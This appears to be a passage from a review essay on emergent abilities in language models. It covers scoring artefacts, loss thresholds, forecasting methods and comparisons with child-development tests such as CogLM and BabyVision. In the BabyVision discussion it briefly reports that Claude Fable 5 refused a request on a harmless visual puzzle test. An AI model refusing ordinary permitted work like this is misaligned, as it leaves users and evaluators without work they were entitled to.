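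The size at which an ability appears varies between model families. LaMDA needed 68 billion weights for the kind of arithmetic that GPT-3 managed with 13 billion. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM's better data and design changes might be responsible. Model size is therefore a poor equivalent of a child's age, because two models of the same size can have very different abilities.

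Whether an ability meets the definition also depends on which models researchers train. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that an ability would not count as emergent if every model in the comparison were large enough to have it.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution about explaining a missing ability by a missing precondition. GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word meanings when given one example. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its design, which reads text in one direction only, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM also reads in one direction, but it passed the test once Google made it large enough.

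### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, three Stanford researchers proposed that many of these jumps came from the way people marked the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, started from the fact that many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all *L* tokens right with probability

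*p*^*L*.

Take an answer that is ten tokens long:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the second row and the last, the model goes from eight correct tokens to almost ten, while its test score goes from 11% to 90%. A short test exaggerates the contrast, because a model with a true score of 0.1% will get nothing right on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, and so will seem to have no ability.

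Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing marking, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. The researchers then re-marked the same answers by counting how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct each one. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When the researchers added questions to the test, even the smallest models did better than chance under the original marking.

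They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. To show that scoring alone could produce a jump, the researchers trained small networks to reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, an "ability" appeared suddenly.

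Schaeffer made the point more strongly in public than in the paper. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) quotes him as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper concludes only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly allows that language models may have emergent abilities.

### Three replies

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* collected responses from other researchers, including Wei, who argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and someone who relies on a model for arithmetic will notice a sharp difference between one that is right 11% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time. His argument supports a jump in usefulness, but it doesn't show that anything inside the model changed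 suddenly.

Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the paper does not explain which measures will show a jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable. Schaeffer and colleagues' equation gives a partial answer for tasks such as long addition. If three models of increasing size get 80%, 90% and 95% of tokens right, each step in size halves the errors, so the next model should get 97.5% right and score about 78% on ten-token answers. A developer who records partial credit can therefore forecast the jump by extrapolation, unless the partial scores are flat too.

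Alex Tamkin of Anthropic thought this did happen, and that some jumps still appeared with continuous measures and on tasks that need only one step. Wei and colleagues had made a similar point a year earlier. They warned that exact-match marking can disguise gradual improvement, but doubted that this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only picks an option. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that picking an option is itself a yes-or-no measure. Resolving the dispute required a multiple-choice test that gave credit for partial confidence in the right option.

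### A threshold in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by loss instead of size. On twelve sets of questions, models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whether they were small models trained for a long time or large models trained for a short time.

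On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. Scores on the other four stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and GSM8K in Chinese.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to the right option, which stayed near 25% until the same threshold. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model assigns to each option and the true value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Assigning 25% to each of four options, which requires no knowledge of the answer, scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models' Brier scores improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75.

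This qualifies some of the evidence against jumps, because Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show LaMDA improving smoothly. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that puts all its confidence in a random one of four options scores 1.5 on average. It can halve that score by spreading its confidence evenly across the options, without getting any better at picking the right one. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could have come from this kind of change in confidence, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not separate it from improvement at picking the right answer.

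The threshold also explains why an ability can appear at different sizes in different models. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of weights *N* roughly as

*L* = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α,

where *L*∞ is the loss of an unlimited model with that much text, and *N*₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to data. If an ability needs a loss below η, it appears once

*N* ≥ *N*₀ (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α).

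With η = 2.2, and invented values of 1.8 for *L*∞, one billion for *N*₀ and 0.3 for α, the ability appears at about 21 billion weights. If more text lowers *L*∞ to 1.7, the ability appears at about 10 billion.

This rule has the same form as Pascual-Leone's theory that a child can solve a task once working memory is large enough. But Pascual-Leone derives the threshold by analysing the task, so he can state it before testing a child, whereas Du and colleagues found theirs from the models' scores. They had no method for calculating the threshold of an ability that no model had yet shown, and they warned that larger models might not reach any new thresholds.

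The threshold shared by four sets of questions is also the closest thing in this research to Piaget's unity claim. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one set is a translation of another and the two exams are alike. A common answer format can't fully explain the shared threshold, since GSM8K asks for a written answer and some of the multiple-choice tests improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the four sets are simply harder than the other tests.

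*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found similar thresholds on artificial sequences. Models of different sizes began to recall earlier material at about the same loss, though the smallest did so at a somewhat higher loss. But developers can't simply apply a figure such as 2.2 to their own models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses hope that researchers will find loss thresholds for advanced reasoning and strategic planning, but offers none.

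### Forecasting by fine-tuning

Forecasters cannot predict a rise from scores that stay flat at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this with the kind of test that nost had recommended. They fine-tuned small models that still scored at chance and found that scores began to rise earlier, at a higher loss. The more examples they used, the earlier the rise began.

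They described each chart of scores as a flat stretch followed by a slope:

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

Here *L* is the model's loss before fine-tuning, *B* is the score at chance, *A* is the steepness of the slope and *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They then fitted a curve to show how *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E* = *k* (log *D*)^α + *C*,

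where *k*, α and *C* are again constants to fit. The forecast comes from following this curve down to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt. The result is the loss at which an ordinary model, without fine-tuning, should start to beat chance.

Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curve with checkpoints of the model with 3 billion weights and checked the result against the models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the best of the small checkpoints to see how far ahead they could still forecast:

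| Test | Computation needed for the ability, relative to the forecasters' best model |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The method also correctly predicted that the second version of OpenLLaMA, which was trained on different text from the first, would start to improve on MMLU at a higher loss. Both losses were measured on the same sample of text.

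These forecasts beat trend extrapolation, which would have predicted no improvement. But the larger models already existed, so Snell and colleagues were predicting results that anyone could look up. Their one forecast of an unknown result was for Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a difficult programming test. The largest of the three open LLaMA 2 models, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16% of the problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the score would start to rise at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on.

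The forecasts also reached only a short way ahead in computation. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI had predicted scores up to 1,000 times ahead in computation on tasks where models had already begun to improve. Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning reveals an ability earlier. It may bring out something the small model has already learned, as nost supposed, or it may speed up a change that had not yet happened.

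Other researchers have looked for measures that can detect very low success rates, or have used correlations among many families of models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* met the standard of advance publication, but it predicted when an ability would appear during training rather than at what model size. Its author fixed a rule for forecasting when networks would learn to copy repeated sequences, then trained ten new small networks in each of two new settings. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten networks in one setting and in nine in the other.

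### Same model, different luck

Most charts of emergent abilities show one trained model at each size, because large models are expensive to train. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when researchers train the same model many times and change only the random seed, the number that sets its starting weights and the order of its training examples.

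In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high once successes outnumbered failures.

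Training only one model of each size can make a gradual change look like a threshold. Suppose training succeeds in 10% of runs for small models, 40% for medium models and 90% for large models. A laboratory that trains one of each has a 49% chance of seeing the small and medium models fail and the large one succeed. It would then look as if only large models can learn the task, although one in ten small models does.

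The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a measure that changes continuously, the highest loss on any token in each answer. The same happened with MMLU. To imitate separate training runs with less computation, the team reset the last part of Qwen2.5, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 80 times and continued its training each time. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, some copies of the version with 500 million weights scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. When the share was over 20%, all 80 copies scored at about the level of guessing or better. The version with 1.5 billion weights reliably reached that level with 10%.

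There was also a real threshold, but it came earlier than a chart of single models would suggest. No one-layer model learned to add longer numbers, however wide it was. Highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers, though most runs still failed.

The two groups match bimodality, one of the eight catastrophe flags that psychologists looked for in children. Zhao and colleagues do not cite catastrophe theory. Their experiments also do not test for divergence, another flag. That test would require models that start almost alike, and different seeds give models entirely different starting weights.

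Bimodality alone is weak evidence of a discontinuity. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can arise without one. The study used Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the input. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a time that varied from seed to seed. By the end of training at step 143,000, all the models with 160 or 410 million weights had made this change, but some of the smaller models had not. Larger models made it earlier on average.

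If each model improves rapidly at a random time and training stops at a fixed point, the models will split into two groups. Those that have already improved do well, and the rest do badly. Larger models improve sooner, and longer training might allow some of the rest to improve too. To find out what models lack before the change, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after it and imposed them on the checkpoint just before. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed except attention to the right parts of the input.

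Waiting doesn't explain Zhao and colleagues' experiment on English questions as easily. To turn "My unicorn that doesn't sleep does move" into a question, a speaker has to move the main clause's "does" to the front. A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will move "doesn't" instead. The training examples fitted both rules. With three layers, models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, and few applied either rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored zero. The models that scored zero had learned to move the first auxiliary, so the same conditions produced two distinct outcomes. That is closer to the two stable states of the cusp model, though Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a small disturbance would push a model from one to the other.

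### Which jumps remain

In late 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for curves of different shapes. The arithmetic jumps in the GPT-3 family come largely from all-or-nothing marking. The threshold that Du and colleagues found on the two exams still appears with continuous measures, but scores climb gradually rather than leap once the loss falls below 2.2. The clearest leaps occur in individual models, as in the Pythia runs, and they become a gradual trend when researchers average over many seeds.

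All of these changes also concern particular tasks. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which it defines as using compact internal descriptions to solve a broad range of problems. A calculator has many capabilities but can't draw analogies between them. A change in this kind of intelligence would be closer to what Piaget meant by a new stage, and a higher score on one test can't establish it.

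None of the main participants in the dispute appears to have used a theory of child development to predict a jump. Gwern extrapolated loss curves, and Snell and colleagues extrapolated curves from fine-tuned models. Wei and colleagues came closest when they mentioned that some models learn grammatical rules in "aha" moments like those reported in human language learning, but they did not use the comparison to make a forecast. Child development would also have been a doubtful guide to the order in which models gain abilities. Children use words in the right sense long before they can add three-digit numbers. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could do a good deal of three-digit addition but could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, though that is harder than using the word correctly.

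## 2022 to 2026: giving children's tests to AI models

Other researchers have given AI models tests like those psychologists give to children. The results are mainly evidence about whether models gain abilities in the same order as children.

### Language skills during training

Children start producing simple sentences such as "The boy sang" at about 12 months, questions at about 30 months, and sentences with a clause inside them, such as "The boy that I saw sang", at about 42 months. *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) tested whether a language model follows the same order. The researchers trained 48 copies of GPT-2 on the same text, each from different random starting weights, and ran 96 tests of grammar and meaning every 100 training steps. Each test used pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and measured how often the model gave the acceptable one the higher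 probability.

All 48 copies beat chance on 64 of the tests, and they learned these in similar orders. Only three tests covered something that other researchers had recorded in children, using the speech of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 months to 6 years. On those three, 46 copies followed the children's order. If each copy had picked one of the six possible orders at random, about eight would have matched it. But the copies shared a design and a training text, so they are closer to one observation than to 48 independent ones.

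The order also depends on what counts as having learned a skill. In the comparison with children, the pass mark was 55% accuracy, and verb agreement in simple sentences came first. When Evanson and colleagues measured how long models took to reach 90% of their final score on each test, agreement in simple sentences was among the last.

The hardest of the three skills was making a verb agree with its subject across a clause, as in "The boys that the girl sees sing". The copies relied on a shortcut, matching the verb to the nearest noun, which works whenever both nouns are singular or both are plural. When one noun was singular and the other plural, the copies did no better than chance. A larger GPT-2, trained on more than 200 times as much text, got over 75% of these sentences right.

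The copies learned skills in parallel rather than one after another, which is closer to Siegler's overlapping waves than to Piaget's staircase. Within the first 300 steps, their scores were already improving on about 95% of the tests they eventually learned. Skills that improve together at different speeds can still look like stages to someone who records only passes and fails. Suppose a learner starts at zero and halves its remaining errors every 1,000 steps in one skill and every 3,000 steps in another. The first skill reaches 90% after about 3,300 steps and the second after about 10,000. An examiner with a 90% pass mark would record the second skill as a fail when the first one passes, although the second is already at 54%.

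In *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024) tracked a wider range of abilities across 1,232 checkpoints of the Pythia models. One test was Raven's matrices, which involves working out the missing item in a three-by-three grid of shapes. Because the models process only text, the researchers replaced each shape with numbers for its type, size and colour. The models improved most on grammar between 250 million and 7 billion tokens of training, and on the matrices between 1 and 20 billion. Children also acquire language before this kind of reasoning, but Shah and colleagues call the match weak. The two periods overlap, and a random guess at the order of two abilities is right half the time.

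### What other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Psychologists often test it with stories like the one in the 2012 roadmap, in which someone moves a ball while Sam is away. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3 from November 2022 solved 93% of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to the stories. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character who reads the label should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and the model still answered that she expected chocolate.

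Kosinski later made the test stricter by counting a task as solved only if a model got eight versions of the story right, including some in which the character's belief was true. The model that had solved 93% of tasks now solved 20%, while GPT-4 solved 75%, which matched six-year-olds. Because the test had changed, GPT-4 was given a lower age than the older model had been, even though GPT-4 was the better model.

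### CogLM: converting scores into ages

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) assigned language models an age based on all four of Piaget's stages. Its test has 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities. An easy question asks whether a ball is still on the table after a cloth covers it. A hard one asks for a sequence of activities that follows several rules, such as fishing before hiking.

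Some questions have only two options and others have as many as five, so guessing works better on some than on others. To correct for this, the researchers gave each question with *k* options the score

(*r* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, a guesser then scores 0% and a perfect student 100%. OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta with 6.7 billion weights, scored −4% on the questions about hidden objects. It got 24 of the 50 right, one fewer than a guesser would expect with two options.

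To link scores to ages, the researchers gave ten questions per ability to people aged 6 to 20 and kept 141 questionnaires. They used most of these to fit a formula that estimates a person's age from a weighted sum of their four stage scores. On the remaining questionnaires, the formula ranked people by age accurately, with a correlation of 0.94. The table shows the average corrected score for each stage, in per cent, and the age from the formula.

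| | Sensorimotor | Preoperational | Concrete | Formal | "Age" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 30 | 19 | 15 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 67 | 68 | 30 | 6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95 | 88 | 64 | 28 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 93 | 83 | 73 | 20.0 |
| Adults | 99 | 90 | 94 | 93 | 21.5 |

With one small exception, the models do worse at each later stage, as the order of child development implies. But the questions also get longer, from an average of 11 to 19 tokens in the first stage to 78 for the planning questions in the last, which also have much longer answer options. A model that does worse on longer questions would show the same pattern whatever stage the questions came from. Abilities from the same stage also don't always appear together. OPT 6.7B scored at chance on hidden objects but 64% on the other ability from that stage, which includes knowing that snow is white.

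The test of infancy is also odd. Wang and colleagues left out reflexes and sensorimotor skills because most language models handle only text. The test of this first stage therefore covers only verbal knowledge about objects, which a model can pick up by reading.

GPT-4's abilities were also more uneven than an age of 20 suggests. It scored 99% on deduction and 59% on planning, where adults scored 100% and 96%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored only 28% on deduction, but the third formal ability, judging how propositions relate, rose only from 49% to 61% between the two models. If one mental structure supported all three abilities, as Piaget's unity claim implies, they should have improved together. No one used CogLM to forecast the jump in deduction, because both models were already available when the team tested them.

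The CogLM team also tried to show that later abilities depend on earlier ones. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to imagine being a small child who lacked a particular ability, then tested it on the others. Its scores on later abilities and school mathematics fell, which the researchers took as evidence that models' abilities depend on one another as people's do. But a model that convincingly imitates a small child should get mathematics wrong even if its own mathematical ability doesn't depend on earlier skills. The experiment that suppressed BERT's attention to grammar during training was a much better test, because it changed what the model could learn.

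### CoreCognition: the order turns round

A multimodal model takes images, and sometimes video, as well as text, so researchers can show it a ball being hidden instead of only describing it. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this in CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions on twelve abilities. In one kind of question, a video shows a ball disappearing under one of several cups, someone shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is.

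The team tested 230 models. People averaged 87.0% and the best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 74.9%. Averaging the published scores within each stage gives these percentages, without a correction for guessing:

| | Sensorimotor | Concrete | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 86 | 87 |
| o1 | 70 | 71 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 57 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67 | 59 | 88 |
| InternVL3-78B | 68 | 59 | 60 |

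The first three models match people on the formal abilities but score well below them on the earlier ones. GPT-4o scored 97% on tool use but 53% on object permanence, where people scored 88%. It scored 43% on perspective taking, which Piaget tested with his three mountains task, while people scored 92%. GPT-4 had correctly answered nearly all of CogLM's written questions about hidden objects, so whether a model appears to have an early ability depends on whether the question is in words or pictures.

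InternVL3-78B does not fit the pattern. It is one of seven models in the published results that scored above 50% on perspective taking but below 35% on understanding what other people want.

The reversal also depends on which abilities are classified as developing late. Li and colleagues put understanding what others want in the formal operational stage, which starts at about age twelve. In the DARPA-supported research, however, 11-month-olds expected a character to keep pursuing the same object. Li and colleagues also put tool use in the formal operational stage, although young children use spoons. Moving these two abilities to an earlier stage would make the models' order look much less like the reverse of a child's.

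Li and colleagues also report that larger models were better at the formal abilities. Size helped significantly less with seven of the nine earlier abilities, and perspective taking got worse as models grew. Scores on object permanence and two other sensorimotor abilities correlated only weakly with scores on most later abilities. If the later abilities relied on these three, models that did well on the three should tend to do well on the later ones too. But correlations can also be weak when most models are close to guessing on an ability, because the differences between their scores are then largely noise.

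The remaining result seems to point the other way, since scores on ten of the twelve abilities strongly predicted how the same models did on most of 26 other public tests. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that higher abilities need core knowledge. But better models tend to be better at most things, just as older children are, so the correlation doesn't show that one ability makes another possible.

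To check whether models understood the questions they got right, the team altered 45 questions, keeping the wording but reversing the correct answer. Many models, including GPT-4o and some other large, high-scoring ones, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions. This suggests that they were matching a familiar scene to its usual answer. In a separate experiment, giving models a short description of the ability being tested raised average accuracy by more than 6%. Some failures may therefore reflect difficulty applying knowledge the model already has, much as Piaget's babies may have known about the hidden object without being able to reach for it.

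### Visual puzzles for young children

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap on puzzles that need very little language. Its 388 puzzles include following one line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow and counting stacked blocks. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, solved 49.7% of them, while 16 adults averaged 94.1%. The adults made no mistakes on the stacked blocks, where no model got more than about a fifth right.

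Children took only 20 of the puzzles. The researchers tested 20 children each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds. In *KidVis*, a similar test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), GPT-5 scored 67.3% and children aged six and seven scored 95.3%, though only three children took part.

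Larger versions of Qwen3-VL did better on BabyVision but not on KidVis. On BabyVision, the versions with 8, 32 and 235 billion weights scored 13%, 17% and 22%. On KidVis, the version with 30 billion weights did slightly worse than the one with 8 billion.

Scores on BabyVision then rose quickly. In July 2026 Kimi (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, published results for several newer models. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, close to the adults' average in January. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.2%, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 14.2% in January. In July, however, the models could write and run Python programs, which can enlarge part of an image or measure it. Fable 5's score may also include answers from another model that took over when Fable 5 refused a request.

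Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without a programming tool in *An Exam for Active Observers*, and the results show how much the tool can add. The test, ActiveVision, has 85 problems that require a person to keep looking back at the picture, for example to trace a rope through its crossings or count the separate fields in an aerial photograph.

| Percentage correct | BabyVision, with Python | ActiveVision, no tools | ActiveVision, with code |
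|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5 | 3.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6 | 10.6 | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2 | 2.4 | 24.7 |
| People | 94.1 | 96.1 | |

The people in the table worked without tools, and only three took ActiveVision. Because the tool made such a difference on ActiveVision, the rise on BabyVision can't be attributed to better vision alone. Developers may also have trained newer models on similar puzzles.

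ActiveVision gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at the errors. When the models listed what lay along a path, most lists went wrong within the first one or two items. When they counted objects, they missed a larger share as the number of objects grew. Partial credit would raise these scores, but the models would still be far behind people.

When using code, the models did best at comparing shapes, since a program can measure them. They had more trouble following paths. In one maze, a model's program treated a shaded hedge as a corridor, and the model failed to detect the error in the picture the program had drawn. The models took 12 to 15 minutes per problem, compared with about half a minute for people.

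BabyVision scores rose sharply in six months, which is a capability jump on that test, whatever the cause. None of the researchers behind these tests had forecast it. Chen and colleagues wrote in January that progress might require new designs or training methods as well as larger models, but they gave no date or score.

### Do models make children's mistakes?

Two learners can get the same score but miss quite different questions. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The tasks covered vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, theory of mind, matrix puzzles and mental rotation (telling a rotated shape from its mirror image).

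Not every child saw every question, because the program chose harder questions for children who were doing well. To put the children on one scale, the researchers gave each child an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *δ*. Apart from an allowance for guessing, the chance of a right answer on most tasks is

*P* = e^(*θ* − *δ*) / (1 + e^(*θ* − *δ*)).

A child whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a child one unit above it has a 73% chance.

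The larger the model, the more closely the relative difficulty of the tasks matched that for children. The models did well on vocabulary, but nearly all scored close to chance on mental rotation, and even the commercial ones did poorly. Within a task, the difficulty of individual questions matched much less closely. Compared with children, the models did relatively better on fractions than on addition, although schools teach addition first. Flat shapes were also easier than solid ones for children to rotate, but harder for models.

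The best evidence for a resemblance to development comes from the wrong answers. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the errors of the smallest models were most like those of less able children, who were often younger. Larger models were more like abler children. Tan and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *d* ln(*d*/*m*),

where *d* is the share of children who chose an option, *m* is the share of the model's runs that chose it, and the sum covers all the options. *D* is zero when the shares are identical.

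This measure can make a guesser look like a young child. Suppose 40% of less able children choose the right answer, 40% choose a tempting wrong one, and 10% choose each of the other two. A model that guesses at random picks each option 25% of the time and gets a *D* of 0.19. A model that is right 97% of the time and spreads its errors evenly gets 1.58. By this measure, the guesser matches the children far better, even though it picks the tempting answer no more often than the others. To show that small models reason like young children, researchers would need evidence that the models choose the same wrong answers as the children more often than guessing would explain.

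### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists noticed a similar pattern long before multimodal models existed. In 1988, Hans Moravec described what is now called Moravec's paradox, that it is easier to make computers do reasoning that adults find hard than to make them see and move as well as small children do. The usual explanation is that natural selection has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do not notice the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not especially good at it.

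Moravec's paradox was a better guide than Piaget's order to what would be difficult for multimodal models. But it is too vague to count as a prediction under the five conditions, since it doesn't specify a test, date or scale. It also gives no indication of how long the difficulty will last, and programming tools have already removed much of it on BabyVision.

These models' training also offers a more direct explanation. Many of them started as language models, and developers later added a component for images and trained the two to work together. Such a model has been trained on a lot of text about levers and pulleys before it processes its first picture. The balance scale networks' order also depended on their training, so it is unsurprising that a model trained first on text is better at what people write about.

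Li and colleagues suggest teaching models core knowledge before large-scale training. They hope the models will then learn more from less data, as children do.

One objection is that a system might become intelligent without developing anything like a child. Li and colleagues reply that core knowledge also appears in other animals and may reflect principles that any intelligent learner needs. If so, they add, even a model that simply keeps growing will eventually acquire it. But then teaching core knowledge first would at most make learning more efficient, which weakens the case for doing so. A fair test would train two models on the same material with the same amount of computation, only one of them in the child's order. In the closest evidence so far, encouraging an early step in BERT's grammar learning did not improve the later step.

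### What a missing ability rules out

GPT-4o scored 78% on mechanical reasoning in CoreCognition, against 88% for people, but only 53% on object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. A developer who tested object permanence first, and believed that AI must acquire it before mechanical reasoning, might have wrongly concluded that mechanical reasoning was still far off.

A defender of the forecast could reply that GPT-4o's mechanical reasoning may be a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar problems, as the altered questions suggest for some abilities. The defender could also reply that GPT-4o may understand object permanence but fail the videos for another reason, such as losing track of the cups. Either could be true, but the forecaster would have to name both tests and their pass marks in advance, and say what result would indicate a shortcut.

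People can use a model that answers their mechanical questions, for good or ill, even if it relies on a shortcut and would fail an infant's test. A low score on an early ability is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a later one.

Forecasts of this kind are safer when the later task contains the earlier one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that can't reliably count, trace and compare in a controlled image cannot become reliable at work such as radiology or industrial inspection. Their argument rests on what the job involves, since radiologists have to search an image thoroughly, and not on the order in which children develop. Brainerd would add that when one task contains another, their order follows largely from their definitions. Even then, a model may not need the earlier skill, because one that cannot trace a line by looking can sometimes write a program that traces it.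 Claude Fable 5 solved 10 of the 25 path-following problems in ActiveVision with code and none without it.

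## 2023 to 2026: forecasts that rank models by school age

Around the time CogLM assigned ages to existing models, people who worked on AI began to assign school ages to future ones.

Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most detailed forecast of this kind in "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler because it could write a few plausible sentences but had trouble counting to five. He compared GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high school student who could write code and solve hard competition problems. He thought another jump of the same size could produce models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He called the comparison with people "highly imperfect", but also wrote that AI was advancing at "roughly 3x the pace of child development". A child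 takes about 13 years to get from preschool to the end of high school, and the models had taken four.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave a similar account in June 2024. Digital Trends quotes her as calling GPT-3 "maybe toddler-level intelligence" and GPT-4 more like a smart high schooler. She expected "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" within a couple of years. When the interviewer pressed her for a date, she said "A year and a half, let's say", or about December 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024) kept her qualification about specific tasks, but a post on X that Digital Trends reproduced left it out and called the next generation "PhD-level".

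When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* also advertised "expert-level intelligence".

Different speakers compared GPT-3 to a toddler, an elementary school pupil or a high school student. Tests also gave inconsistent ages. GPT-4 performed at the level of a 20-year-old on CogLM, but at the level of a six-year-old on Kosinski's stories about false beliefs.

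### Where the year 2027 comes from

Aschenbrenner reached his date by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of growth in what he called effective compute. This combines the computation companies use for training with the efficiency of their algorithms, since a method that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result has the same effect as a computer ten times larger. He did not include a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", in this measure. Unhobbling covers changes that let a model make better use of what it has learned, such as tools or time to work through a problem.

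| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 3,000–10,000 times | 100–1,000 times |
| Algorithms | 10–100 times | 10–1,000 times |
| Both together | About 30,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 1 million times, best guess 100,000 |
| Unhobbling | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent that works alone |

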